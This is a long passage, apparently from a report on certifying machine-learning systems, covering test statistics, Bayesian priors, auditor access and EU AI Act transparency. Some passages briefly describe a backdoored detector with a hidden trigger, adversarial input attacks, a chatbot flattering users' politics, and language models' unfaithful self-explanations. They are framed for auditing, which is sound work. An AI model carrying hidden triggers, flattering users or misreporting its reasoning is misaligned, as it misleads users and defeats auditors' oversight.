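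The detector misses 10 of the 500 dark nuts and 1 of the 500 light ones. That is 1.1 per cent of the test set, which would be over the limit. But dark nuts make up only a tenth of the mouldy nuts in the deliveries, so the reweighted miss rate is

0.1 × 2% + 0.9 × 0.2% = 0.38%

If all 20 doubtful nuts count as mouldy nuts that the detector missed, the rate rises to 0.76 per cent. Both figures are below the limit, before any allowance for chance. A sceptic can also use the record to check the weights. The reweighted result would exceed 1 per cent only if dark nuts made up more than about 44 per cent of the mouldy nuts, and the factory's delivery counts should be good enough to rule that out.

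The laboratory is right to list the synthetic nuts on a separate line, because it lacks the kind of mathematical argument that Nessler and colleagues require for such samples. Adding the 40 nuts to the total would have improved the score without making any real jar safer.

### How much an approximation can change the error rate

Reweighting deals with differences that somebody has measured. For the rest, there is a mathematical limit on the damage. Let *P* be the distribution of inputs in the test and *Q* the distribution in use. The total variation distance between them is

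TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|

where the sum runs over all possible inputs (for continuous inputs, an integral takes its place). The distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no inputs in common. It also equals the largest difference between the probabilities that *P* and *Q* give to any set of inputs. The inputs that a model gets wrong are one such set, so its error rates under the two distributions satisfy

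|R_P(f) − R_Q(f)| ≤ TV(P, Q)

With a distance of 0.05, the error rate in use can differ from the error rate in the test by at most five percentage points. A difference this large is possible in the metal parts example. Suppose the share of red parts rises from 20 to 25 per cent and nothing else changes, which is a distance of 0.05. The error rate of a system that gets every blue part right and every red part wrong rises from 20 to 25 per cent. A system that is equally good on both colours has the same error rate as before. The limit has to allow for the worst case because it holds for every possible model.

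For most models the actual change is much smaller. The share of dogs in the first tester's pictures was about 33 percentage points too low, so the distance from the German mix was 0.33. But the program's error rates for the two animals differ by only ten points, so its accuracy changed by 3.3 points rather than 33.

The bound holds only if the correct answer to each input stays the same. Suppose the factory receives the same kinds of nuts, but nuts with a faint grey film now count as mouldy under a new food safety rule. The photographs have the same distribution, so the distance is zero. But the detector still passes those nuts, so its miss rate could rise steeply. Replacing the factory's inspectors with stricter ones could have a similar effect. The record should therefore include the labelling rule as well as the choice of nuts.

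The total distance along a chain of approximations is at most the sum of the distances at each step. If the written definition is within 0.02 of the intended domain, and the available population is within 0.03 of the definition, the population is within 0.05 of the intended domain. The last step, drawing the test set, needs separate treatment because a random sample of 1,000 nuts differs from its population by chance. The standard formulas for sampling error account for this difference.

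### Why the distance is hard to estimate

Directly comparing a set of test photographs with a set from the belt does not give a useful measure of the distance. No two photographs agree in every pixel, so the sets share no photographs and the calculated distance is 1, even if both sets came from the same delivery.

Testers can instead sort the photographs into classes by features such as variety, brightness and size, and compare the share in each class. If the classes are too coarse, the measured difference may be far too low. For example, the two piles may contain equal shares of dark nuts although the mould on them is grey in one and white in the other. Chance also makes samples look different when the classes are very fine. Two random samples of 10,000 nuts from the same belt, sorted into 1,000 equally common classes, will typically seem about 0.18 apart.

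To help with the search, the testers can train a second network to predict which pile a photograph came from, then test it on new photographs, half from each pile. If it is right 52.5 per cent of the time, the distance is at least 0.05, apart from sampling error. If it does no better than chance, the piles may be similar or the network may be too weak to detect the difference. Other statistical tests can also miss differences in complicated data. Schweighofer and colleagues cite a 2015 paper by Ramdas and others on the "decreasing power" of two common families of such tests in high dimensions, and photographs have thousands of dimensions.

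All these methods also need samples from both distributions. The factory has no photographs of the nuts it will buy at short notice in February, which is why the test does not include them. It estimated from past purchases that these nuts will make up 5 per cent of the mouldy nuts.

The bound is also too loose to guarantee a strict limit. If those nuts were the only omission, a distance of 0.05 would allow the miss rate to rise from 0.38 per cent to almost 5.4 per cent, far above the permitted 1 per cent. To guarantee the limit with this bound, the factory would have to show a distance of about 0.006 or less, and none of the methods above could do that.

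It can also calculate how badly the detector would have to do on the missing nuts, those bought at short notice, to put the factory over its limit. The other 95 per cent contribute 0.36 points to the overall miss rate, which leaves 0.64 points for the missing nuts. The factory would stay within its limit unless the detector missed about 13 per cent of the mouldy nuts in that group, more than six times its miss rate on dark nuts. The laboratory could buy a few sacks from the sellers the factory used last year, pick out the mouldy nuts and test whether the detector's miss rate on them approaches 13 per cent.

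## How much testing is enough, and what process evidence can add

Even a laboratory that could sample the season's nuts perfectly would test only some of them, so a detector might score well because it is good or because the sample happened to contain easy nuts. Testers can't remove this doubt, but they can calculate how many samples would reduce it to an agreed level. When failures must be very rare, that number is too large to test before release. Certifiers who rely on process evidence instead have to decide how much weight to give it.

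### An acceptance test

Schweighofer and colleagues give the example of a classifier that must be 90 per cent accurate and scores 94 per cent in a test. Whether it qualifies depends on how many samples it was tested on.

The testers start from the assumption that the system is not good enough. If *a* is its true accuracy over the whole application domain, the two hypotheses are

H₀: a ≤ 0.90

H₁: a > 0.90

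The observed 94 per cent appears in neither hypothesis, because nobody disputes it. The testers calculate the p-value, which is the probability that a system with a true accuracy of exactly 90 per cent would score at least 94 per cent by luck. If the p-value is below a limit fixed in advance, usually 5 per cent, they reject the null hypothesis, H₀, and the system qualifies.

| Samples | Correct | p-value | Lower limit for the true accuracy (95% confidence) | Outcome |
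|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 94 | 0.117 | 88.5% | Does not qualify |
| 200 | 188 | 0.032 | 90.4% | Qualifies |

With 100 samples, a classifier right at the 90 per cent limit would do at least this well almost 12 times in 100 (a probability of 0.117), so the good score could easily be luck. The test used too few samples to rule out an accuracy below 90 per cent, but it doesn't show that the accuracy is that low. The figure of 0.117 is not the probability that the classifier is inadequate, because that also depends on how plausible inadequacy was before the test.

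Testers can accept an inadequate system (a type I error) or reject a good one (a type II error). The 5 per cent limit controls only the risk of wrong acceptance. To pass with 100 samples, the classifier may make at most four mistakes. If its true accuracy is 94 per cent, it will pass only about 28 per cent of the time. With 200 samples, it may make up to 12 mistakes and will pass about 58 per cent of the time. Schweighofer and colleagues point out that a stricter limit on one error makes the other more likely. That is true for a fixed number of samples, but more samples can reduce both risks.

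*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* includes a standard formula for the number of samples that keeps both errors within chosen limits:

n ≥ [z₁ √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z₂ √(p(1 − p))]² / (p₀ − p)²

Here *p₀* is the highest acceptable error rate and *p* is the system's expected error rate. *z₁* is 1.645 for a 5 per cent risk of accepting a system whose error rate is at the limit, and *z₂* is 0.842 for a 20 per cent risk of rejecting a system that has the expected rate. For a limit of 10 per cent and an expected error rate of 6 per cent, the formula gives about 300 samples. Reducing the risk of wrong rejection to 5 per cent as well raises this to about 490.

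The number of test cases needed rises steeply as the system's true error rate approaches the limit. Suppose the hazelnut factory's detector is allowed to miss 1 per cent of mouldy nuts and actually misses half a per cent. To pass a test on 1,000 mouldy nuts, it must miss no more than four, and it would pass only about 44 per cent of the time. Raising that chance to 80 per cent would require about 2,000 mouldy nuts. Since one nut in 1,000 is mouldy, the laboratory would have to go through about two million nuts to find them.

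A test report should also state which error its 5 per cent significance level refers to. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* starts from the hypothesis that the system is good, so its significance level is the risk of rejecting a good system, which mainly concerns the provider. A certifier could mistake a 5 per cent level for a bad system's chance of passing, which the test may not have limited. The testers must also fix the number of samples beforehand. Where a p-value below 0.05 counts as a pass, adding samples until the p-value drops below that threshold gives an inadequate system many chances to pass.

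### Several requirements at once

Suppose the program that sorts job applications must be 90 per cent accurate for each of ten groups of applicants, and its true accuracy is exactly 90 per cent for all of them. Each test then has a 5 per cent chance of a false pass. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false pass is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 40 per cent

Statisticians call this the family-wise error rate. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error by the number of tests. With ten tests, each p-value must be below 0.005, which keeps the chance of any false pass to at most 5 per cent. In the earlier example, the correction raises the number of samples needed for each group from about 300 to about 590. Schweighofer and colleagues warn that the correction can be too strict when there are many tests, and mention that more refined methods exist.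 Retesting an updated model also adds to the number of tests.

Schweighofer and colleagues want the system to meet all its requirements at a family-wise level of significance. This is stricter than necessary if the only decision is whether to issue one certificate and the program must pass all ten tests to get it, because a program that is inadequate for one group has at most a 5 per cent chance of passing that group's test. The family-wise correction is necessary if the provider will make a separate claim about each group or may pick out the groups with the best results.

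Requiring the program to pass every test creates the opposite problem, because a good program can easily fail one of them. If it has an 80 per cent chance of passing each test, it has only about an 11 per cent chance of passing all ten. For an 80 per cent chance overall, it needs about a 98 per cent chance in each. For a program that is 94 per cent accurate in every group, this takes about 590 samples per group without the Bonferroni correction and 980 with it. The laboratory would need 5,900 or 9,800 applications in total, instead of the 300 that were enough for one overall test. Collecting enough samples is hardest for small groups, such as the people over 70 whose photographs the developers of the emotion recogniser couldn't find.

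### Counting tests without a failure

For a dangerous failure, a certifier may want to see none at all in the test. If a system fails with probability *p* each time, and the tests are independent, it passes *n* tests in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To support a failure rate below *p* at 95 per cent confidence, the testers need enough tests that a system with rate *p* would pass them all at most 5 per cent of the time:

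(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

The approximation works because ln 0.05 is about −3 and, for small *p*, ln(1 − p) is about −p.

| Failure rate to support | Failure-free tests needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | About 3 million |

If one test fails, the testers can still support a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, but they need about 4,740 tests rather than 2,995.

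Systems that are better than required can still fail this test. A system that fails once in 2,000 demands, half the permitted rate of 1 in 1,000, has only a 22 per cent chance of completing 2,995 tests without a failure. Even a system ten times as good as required would fail the test about a quarter of the time. A provider who wants to be fairly sure of passing must either build a system much better than the certified limit or run a longer test that allows a few failures.

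### One failure in a billion hours

Aviation's target for catastrophic failures is one in a billion flight hours. Demonstrating this by testing would require about three billion hours without a failure, which is some 340,000 years for one copy of the system, or 340 years for a thousand copies running day and night. The target is not excessive, because even at that rate, just one of an aircraft's many critical systems would have about a one in ten chance of causing such a failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993, *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*).

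Two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, made the calculation for a requirement ten times as strict, a one in a billion chance of failure in a whole ten-hour flight. They calculated how long testers would wait on average for a first failure:

| Copies under test | Average wait |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,141,550 years |
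| 10 | 114,155 years |
| 100 | 11,415 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

Fault-tolerant flight systems are so expensive that testers can rarely afford more than ten copies, according to Butler and Finelli.

They also examined several shortcuts, such as running the software faster than in real life. This would work for a system that handles one input a month. If each input took a tenth of a second, a computer could test the system sufficiently in 16 days. But flight controls process ten or more inputs a second, so running them faster would save little time.

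Developers can also fix each fault as it appears and extrapolate from the falling failure rate. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an experimental program. They estimated that developers would have to remove 23 faults before the program was reliable enough, and that the last fault would take about 340,000 years to appear.

Having separate teams write three versions of the program and letting them vote is more promising, but it doesn't shorten the testing. If each version fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, two or more versions will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. But programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson that Butler and Finelli describe, 27 versions of a program processed a million inputs, and far more of their failures coincided than independence would predict. Two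 mould detectors trained on the same photographs could likewise both overlook grey mould on dark nuts. Because testers can't assume independence, they would have to show that two versions almost never fail together, and that would take as long as testing a single version would have.

These limits explain why DO-178C sets no failure rate for software. An earlier edition, quoted by Littlewood and Strigini, states that its writers looked for numerical requirements but found no estimation method they could trust enough. They asked for good practice and documentation instead, which Littlewood and Strigini think "fall far short of providing the assurance needed". According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-critical electronics, highly recommends probabilistic testing at its most demanding level but also recognises that such tests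 can hardly ever demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

Engineers can sometimes avoid the problem by designing the rest of the system to depend less on the software. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear power guidelines from that period, which barred anyone from assuming that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. Any further safety had to come from separate protection. About 30,000 failure-free tests would support a failure rate of one in 10,000, and a laboratory can run that many if each test is short.

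### What road miles can show

Fatal car crashes are relatively common, but showing that self-driving cars cause no more of them than human drivers would still take years of test driving. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation used a rate of about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles on American roads. They calculated that a company would have to drive its cars 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that they were no worse. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and a half years. *CUBICS* (2026), which deals with safety-relevant learned components, still describes mileage alone as an impractical way to show that catastrophic events are rare.

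Driverless taxis have now driven enough miles for some comparisons with human drivers. Waymo, which runs them in several American cities, has published analyses finding that its cars are involved in far fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

This is strong evidence about injuries, which happen often enough to measure, though the result depends on which human drivers Waymo used for comparison. It is weaker evidence about deaths, which are so rare that even Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles would be enough only if nobody had died.

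The evidence also arrived only after deployment. A regulator deciding whether to admit the first driverless taxis had no data from these miles, and Waymo couldn't collect any without permission to drive. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes one answer, confidence bootstrapping, in which a company releases its vehicles in stages. The early stages expose few people to risk while little is known about the vehicles' safety, and each period of safe driving supports a prediction for the next, somewhat larger stage. The regulator still needs some reason to permit the first stage.

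### Process evidence as a starting belief

That reason could come from the development process. Delseny and colleagues observe that counting failures gives an objective estimate when they are likely to occur in tests, but that engineers have to work with degrees of belief when failures are rare. Bayes' theorem combines these beliefs with test results. Before the test, an assessor gives each possible failure rate a probability, called the prior. The assessor then adjusts each probability according to how well that rate would have predicted the test results.

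Suppose a system fails either once in 10,000 uses or once in 1,000. One assessor has read the development records, found them excellent and gives the better rate a probability of 0.9. Another has seen no records and gives it 0.5. The system then passes 500 tests. At the better rate, the chance of this is 0.9999⁵⁰⁰, or 0.951, and at the worse rate it is 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or 0.606. The assessors' new probabilities for the better rate are

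(0.9 × 0.951) / (0.9 × 0.951 + 0.1 × 0.606) = 0.93

(0.5 × 0.951) / (0.5 × 0.951 + 0.5 × 0.606) = 0.61

The 500 tests changed both opinions only slightly, because even the worse system would usually pass them. The next table adds a third assessor, who found the records alarming and started at 0.1.

| Tests passed | Starting at 0.9 | Starting at 0.5 | Starting at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
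| 500 | 0.93 | 0.61 | 0.15 |
| 3,000 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.62 |
| 10,000 | More than 0.999 | More than 0.999 | 0.999 |

Process evidence therefore matters most when the tests can't tell a good system from a bad one. To be 95 per cent sure of the better rate, the assessor who started at 0.9 needs about 830 failure-free tests, and the one who started at 0.5 needs about 3,270. If the good records justify the higher prior, they reduce the number of tests needed by about 2,440.

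A failed test lowers confidence in a system even when its development records are good. If just one of the 500 tests fails, the first assessor's probability drops from 0.9 to 0.59 and the second's from 0.5 to 0.14, since a failure is ten times as likely at the worse failure rate.

Tests provide almost no evidence about the rarest failures. Suppose an aircraft system fails either once in a billion hours or once in 100 million, and it runs for 10,000 hours without a failure. An assessor who gave the lower rate a probability of 0.9 before the test would give it about 0.90001 afterwards. Littlewood and Strigini reach the same conclusion with a continuous range of possible rates. A certifier who can test a system for only a thousand hours essentially has to believe beforehand that it has an even chance of running for a million hours without failing in order to believe it afterwards. An assessor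 who starts out knowing nothing about the failure rate can expect, with even odds, only as many more failure-free hours as the system has already run.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

Real systems have more than two possible failure rates, and few assessors could defend a precise probability for each. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) describes the usual difficulty as finding a prior that captures all of the assessor's beliefs and nothing more. Good development records might convince an assessor that the failure rate is 90 per cent likely to be at most 1 in 10,000, but they would hardly show how the other 10 per cent is distributed across higher rates.

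In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only the part of the prior that the evidence supports, then calculates the result for the least favourable prior that fits it. Suppose the assessor is 90 per cent confident that the failure rate is no worse than 1 in 10,000, and wants to claim that it is no worse than 1 in 1,000. The least favourable prior puts the 90 per cent at exactly 1 in 10,000, the worst rate the assessor's statement allows. It puts the other 10 per cent just above 1 in 1,000, where the claim is false but the system would still pass many tests. After 500 passes, confidence in the claim is 0.93, as in the example with two rates, and it would be at least that high under any other prior that fits the statement.

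The method also shows how tests and records can support each other. Before any test, the unexplained 10 per cent could be the chance that the system always fails, so the assessor must allow for a 10 per cent chance of failure on the next use. After 500 passes, a system that always fails is practically ruled out, and the highest possible chance of failure on the next use falls to about 1 in 5,600. An assessor with only the 500 tests, who initially treated all failure rates as equally likely, would calculate a chance of 1 in 502.

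Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues developed an early version of this reasoning in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (2011) because they thought expert judgement, and doubt about it, would always be part of a safety case. Salako and Muhammad show in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) that caution can greatly increase the number of tests needed. In one example, the assessor wants to be about 99 per cent sure that software will handle its next 46 uses without failing. With a prior that treats all failure rates as equally likely, this takes 4,602 failure-free tests. If the assessor commits only to the probabilities that this prior gives to three broad ranges of failure rate, it takes 46,861.

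Too vague a prior can make testing useless. Suppose the assessor states only how likely the failure rate is to be below 1 in 10,000, and one test fails. Salako and Muhammad prove that no number of later successes can then guarantee any chance of success on future uses. The assessor's statement is consistent with a prior under which the software either never fails or almost always does. The failed test rules out the first possibility, leaving only software that almost always fails. To avoid this, the assessor needs evidence that the software is very reliable but not perfect. Salako and Muhammad defend the result, which may seem absurd, as a sign that the stated beliefs are too weak to support the claim.

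A cautious prior doesn't correct faults in the test data. The usual calculations assume that the tests are independent, and Salako and Muhammad report that small departures from independence can change the result significantly. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) extends the method to cases where assessors doubt that their tests are independent.

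The records of failures may also be too crude. Salako and Muhammad (2026) consider a safety monitor that can stop a self-driving car's planned manoeuvre. In 50,000 decisions, it might intervene twice without need and twice fail to intervene when it should. If the log records only the total of four failures, assessors can't tell how many were missed interventions, which are the dangerous kind. Salako and Muhammad found that even assessors who try to interpret such a log cautiously can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions. A more detailed log is hard to produce, because once the car has braked, nobody can observe what would have happened if it hadn't. Engineers have to reconstruct that, usually by simulation, which can also be wrong.

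### What could justify the prior

None of this mathematics shows that good development records deserve a prior of 0.9. The most direct support would be a track record. If a company has used the same method on *n* earlier products, all of which were reliable enough, and the assessor started with no opinion of the method, Littlewood and Strigini give the probability that the next product will be reliable enough too as

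(n + 1) / (n + 2)

Eight successes out of eight give a prior of exactly 0.9. But somebody must know that each of those products failed less than once in 10,000 uses. Showing this at 95 per cent confidence takes about 30,000 failure-free tests or uses per product, or about 240,000 in all. The prior they justify then saves only about 2,440 tests. A company with years of reliable failure reports from its customers may already have this information, but a company with a new method does not, even if it holds a certificate.

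The formula also assumes that every project has the same chance of success. Littlewood and Strigini note that nobody has a convincing measure of how similar two software products or development processes are, and conclude that a good method by itself can support only modest claims. Similarity is even harder to judge in machine learning, because two training runs that differ only in their random starting values can produce models with different weaknesses. The medical studies of prediction models don't help estimate the chance of success, because they did not measure how often a careful process produced a model that met a given failure rate.

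Evidence can also come from operating the same system in different conditions. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) applies conservative Bayesian inference to a self-driving vehicle that moves to a new area, with a prior confidence of 0.8. In its numerical example, 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old area can replace about 120 in the new one. The old evidence counts only if the assessor has grounds to think that the new area is no more dangerous.

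An assessor must also decide what each record is evidence of. A log showing that no developer opened the folder of test photographs is a reason to trust the test result, but it doesn't make a low failure rate more likely. A record showing that the team found and corrected 400 wrong labels might make a low failure rate more likely. *CUBICS* warns that priors can be subjective and that pieces of evidence may be correlated. For example, if one careless team both wrote the development records and drew the test samples, the assessor can't treat the two as independent reasons for confidence.

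The provider benefits from a high prior, so somebody else should set it, before seeing the test results. A certifier could also publish the outcome for several priors, as in the table of three assessors. After 10,000 passed tests, the choice between their priors would hardly matter, because even the most sceptical assessor ends at 0.999. After 500, the three end at 0.93, 0.61 and 0.15, so certification depends on which assessor the certifier believes.

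## What transparency contributes to certification

An assessor who starts with a probability of 0.9 that a system is good must have seen records that justify it, and the provider decides which records to show unless the law intervenes. Access for certifiers is one meaning of transparency. People also use the word for the information that comes with a product, for what the public can find out about it, and for explanations of a model's decisions. The four do different work in certification:

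| Kind of transparency | What it can help establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The certifier's access to data, code and model | Whether the test was sound, and whether the model has certain hidden faults | How often the system fails in use, unless somebody also measures it |
| Information for users | What the provider promises, and for which cases | Whether the promise is true |
| Public disclosure | What somebody certified, and on what grounds | Whether the unpublished evidence is any good |
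| Explanations of decisions | That the model relies on something irrelevant | That it relies on the right things |

### How much the certifier may see

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes several levels of access. With black-box access, auditors can only submit inputs and look at the outputs. White-box access adds the weights, the intermediate calculations and permission to train the model further. Grey-box access lies between the two. Auditors with "outside-the-box" access can also see the training data, the code, the documentation and the developer's own test results.

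Auditors with only black-box access can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs, so they have to guess which ones matter. They can easily miss a fault that needs an unusual input, such as a poisoned mould detector that passes any nut when a blue dot is present. They also can't study the parts of a system separately. If a filter blocks dangerous requests to a chatbot, an auditor sees only the refusals, not what the model would answer if a request got past the filter.

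The weights make deliberate attacks much easier to find. Schweighofer and colleagues write the attacker's problem as

max L(f(x + δ), y) over all δ with ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε

The attacker looks for a small change *δ* to the input *x* that maximizes the loss *L* of the model *f*, where *y* is the correct answer. The limit *ε* on the size of the change keeps it hard to notice. For images, *ε* is often 8/255, which lets each pixel become lighter or darker by at most 8 of 255 steps. An auditor with the model's weights can calculate in one pass how the loss responds to every pixel. Without the weights, the simplest method is to change one pixel at a time and watch the output. On a grey photograph of 100 by 100 pixels, this takes about 10,000 queries for each step of the search. Better black-box methods exist, but Casper and colleagues describe many of them as indirect or inefficient versions of white-box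 methods.

Outsiders may not need the weights to mount such an attack. An input that fools one model often fools another trained for the same task, so a banned football supporter could develop one on a substitute model. Keeping the weights from the certifier would not prevent this.

Access to training data has also allowed researchers to find hateful material and images of child abuse that others had overlooked in widely used datasets. Auditors who can read the developer's own test reports can concentrate on what the developer did not test.

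*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box audits as the necessary minimum because they provide concrete evidence about the particular system, work for any type of model, and show outputs that users would get. They also carry less risk than giving auditors more access. The paper does not settle when auditors need that additional access.

How much access to a model a certifier needs depends on the claim being certified. Queries are enough to check whether a mould detector misses at most 1 per cent of mouldy nuts, provided the certifier can also verify where the test nuts came from. Ordinary queries can't rule out a hidden trigger, however. White-box methods improve the search for one, but they can't yet rule it out in a large model, because analysing a model of that size thoroughly is still an unsolved problem.

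Companies object that auditors could leak their trade secrets. While lobbying on the draft AI Act in 2021, Google said there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than direct access to source code, such as auditing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. It is reasonable for performance, since nobody can read an error rate from training code. But auditors ask for more than source code. To look for poisoned photographs, for example, an auditor needs the training data.

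Casper and colleagues propose three kinds of protection:

- Auditors could run their analyses through an interface to the company's servers, without being able to copy the weights. They could first develop their tests on mock versions of the model and data.
- They could work in a secure room at the company, much as international inspectors visit nuclear facilities.
- Contracts and laws could bind them to confidentiality and forbid conflicts of interest, as in financial auditing.

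The interface is the least mature of these. Some intermediate values would let an auditor reconstruct the weights, and researchers are still working out how to give enough access without that risk. Casper and colleagues also point out that AI companies regularly try to recruit each other's researchers, who may be more likely than auditors to pass on what they know.

The AI Act, adopted in 2024, lets notified bodies see the model only as a last resort. The European Commission's text of Annex VII makes this access subject to EU law on intellectual property and trade secrets. The Act does not specify how a notified body should resolve a dispute with a provider over access.

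Team-NB's *European Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a position paper from the European association of notified bodies for medical devices, says that these bodies may also need independent, well-documented datasets to run tests beyond their review of the manufacturer's files. This is reasonable, because a body that has only the manufacturer's X-rays can look for duplicates and wrong labels but can't measure how well the system works on patients the manufacturer never included.

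Casper and colleagues also want auditors to disclose what access they had. If a certificate states only that the auditors found no weakness, a buyer can't tell whether they spent an afternoon typing questions or a month working with the weights.

### What users need to know

Many high-risk systems only propose a decision, which a doctor or recruiter can accept or reject. Nessler and colleagues observe that people usually mistrust such a system at first and become overconfident after using it for a while. They argue that users can supervise a system effectively only if they know its defined domain, the risks that the provider has accepted and the results of the statistical tests. For example, a doctor has to know the domain to judge whether a patient falls inside it, because the published accuracy applies only to patients who do.

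The provider must also define who the users are, because users differ in their ability to check the system's output. A car driver can usually see whether a route suggested by the navigation system is legal and passable, but somebody who uses an app to identify mushrooms probably can't check its answer, and may eat a poisonous mushroom if the app is wrong.

European Commission's *Article 13* sets out what the instructions for a high-risk system must contain. It covers much of what Nessler and colleagues ask for, but less precisely:

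| What users should know | What Article 13 requires | What it does not expressly require |
|---|---|---|
| The domain | The intended purpose and, "when appropriate", specifications for the inputs | How the testers drew their samples |
| The accepted risks | Known or foreseeable circumstances that may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights | The failure rate that the provider considers acceptable |
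| The test results | The accuracy and its metrics and, "when appropriate", the performance for particular groups | The number of test cases and the margin of error |

Providers must also give any other relevant information about the test data, when appropriate. A certifier could use this requirement to demand a description of the sampling, but a provider could argue that such a description wasn't appropriate. Article 13 goes further than Nessler and colleagues in other respects. The instructions must describe circumstances that may affect the expected accuracy, the measures for human oversight, the necessary maintenance and, where relevant, how to collect and interpret the logs.

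The mushroom app is a good example of why the sampling matters. Suppose it recognises 99 per cent of edible mushrooms and 80 per cent of poisonous ones. The provider tests it on photographs from experienced pickers, 90 per cent of whose finds are edible. Beginners pick whatever looks good, and half of it is poisonous. If the app is equally good at recognising each type for both groups, 1,000 finds would give these results:

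| | Experienced pickers | Beginners |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 97.1% | 89.5% |
| Mushrooms the app calls edible | 911 | 595 |
| Poisonous mushrooms among these | 20 (1 in 46) | 100 (1 in 6) |

The provider could truthfully advertise an accuracy of 97 per cent. But if a beginner bought the app because of this figure, one in six of the mushrooms it called edible would be poisonous. To see the danger in advance, the beginner would need to know who took the test photographs, and preferably the separate figures for edible and poisonous mushrooms.

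Nessler and colleagues present no experiment showing that users who receive this information catch more errors. A busy doctor may never open the instructions, or may read them once and still become overconfident. The information is necessary for an informed judgement, but a certifier would have to test whether oversight works by giving users some wrong outputs and counting how many they reject.

### What an explanation can reveal

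Explanation methods are meant to show why a model made a prediction. Two of the best known, LIME and SHAP, estimate how much each part of an input contributed to a single prediction. Black-box methods change parts of the input and measure how the output changes, while others use the model's weights. For a photograph, the explanation is often a heat map showing which areas most influenced the prediction.

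Schweighofer and colleagues argue that current transparency methods can help reveal that a model uses a wrong feature, such as a watermark, but can't confirm that it uses the right ones. They do not treat these methods as a direct reason to trust a model's predictions.

Data leakage can lead a model to learn the wrong feature. In a hypothetical example, a model is trained to identify birds by their calls, but the recordings of different species come from different sources, only some of which compress their audio files. The model learns to recognise the file formats instead of the calls. It will do well on test recordings from the same sources, but may fail in use, when every recording has the same format.

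A heat map of the sound might reveal that a model is relying on the recordings' compressed format rather than the birds' calls. Compression often removes very high frequencies, so if the model relied on a band far above the calls, an auditor would have good reason to suspect the format. But if the heat map highlighted the calls themselves, the auditor could not conclude that the model recognised birds, because compression also alters the calls slightly. A better check would be to save all the test recordings in the compressed format and measure the accuracy again. If it collapsed, the model had been relying on the format. The heat map would be useful here mainly because it suggested this test, which an auditor could also have thought of after asking where the recordings came from.

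Research on real audio models offers some support for such tools. According to the literature review in *Bridging Neural Representations and Symbolic Semantics in Audio Classification* (2026), a comparison of three explanation methods on emotional speech, environmental sounds and clinical recordings found that the methods can help developers check whether a model attends to meaningful patterns. Another study found that different methods can provide complementary evidence. But most of these methods show only which parts of the input mattered, not what the network's internal units represent.

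Other findings are less encouraging. Casper and colleagues cite research in which black-box explanations did not reliably identify which input features had caused a decision. Someone who wants to hide a harmful decision can also manipulate such methods to produce a harmless explanation. Language models' explanations of their own answers tend not to match how the models reached those answers. Schweighofer and colleagues doubt that current explanation methods help users much in practice. In their audits, they have seen people become overconfident in a model because a heat map highlighted the centre of the right object.

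Methods that examine the model's internal values could eventually provide stronger evidence. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that may flatter its users' political views. An auditor could train a separate program to tell from the chatbot's internal values whether the user is conservative or liberal. If this proved impossible, it would be better evidence against that kind of flattery than any number of sample conversations, provided the auditor had first ruled out that the program was too weak to find the information.

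Explanations also have a legal purpose. The law firm Taylor Wessing summarises Article 86 of the AI Act as a right to learn the main elements of certain harmful decisions and the role an AI system played in them. A rejected job applicant might find out that the sorting program ranked her last and the recruiter followed its ranking. This could help her contest the decision, but a certifier couldn't use it to determine how often the program rejects suitable people.

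Providers may also add explanations to comply with Article 13. aai-institute's *Transparency and Provision of Information*, an engineering guide to the Act, recommends explanation techniques for several of its requirements. A certifier should check how users respond to these explanations. A recruiter who sees a neat list of reasons beside each score may become more confident in wrong scores as well as right ones.

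### What the public can find out

The public sees much less than a notified body does. The European Commission's *Annex VIII* lists what providers must enter in an EU database of high-risk systems. An entry includes the system's purpose, a concise description of its inputs and operating logic, the declaration of conformity, a copy of any certificate from a notified body, and the instructions for use. The entry has no separate field for test reports. The rejected applicant could look up the accuracy that the program's maker declares, but not the test it is based on. She would find no outside certificate either, because makers of such programs assess their own products.

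The database also has gaps. Providers do not have to submit instructions for systems used in law enforcement, migration or border control. According to the register's website, the European Commission's *High-Risk AI Systems Database*, some security-relevant entries are visible only to supervisory authorities. Safety components for road traffic or for the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity belong in national databases instead, according to the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

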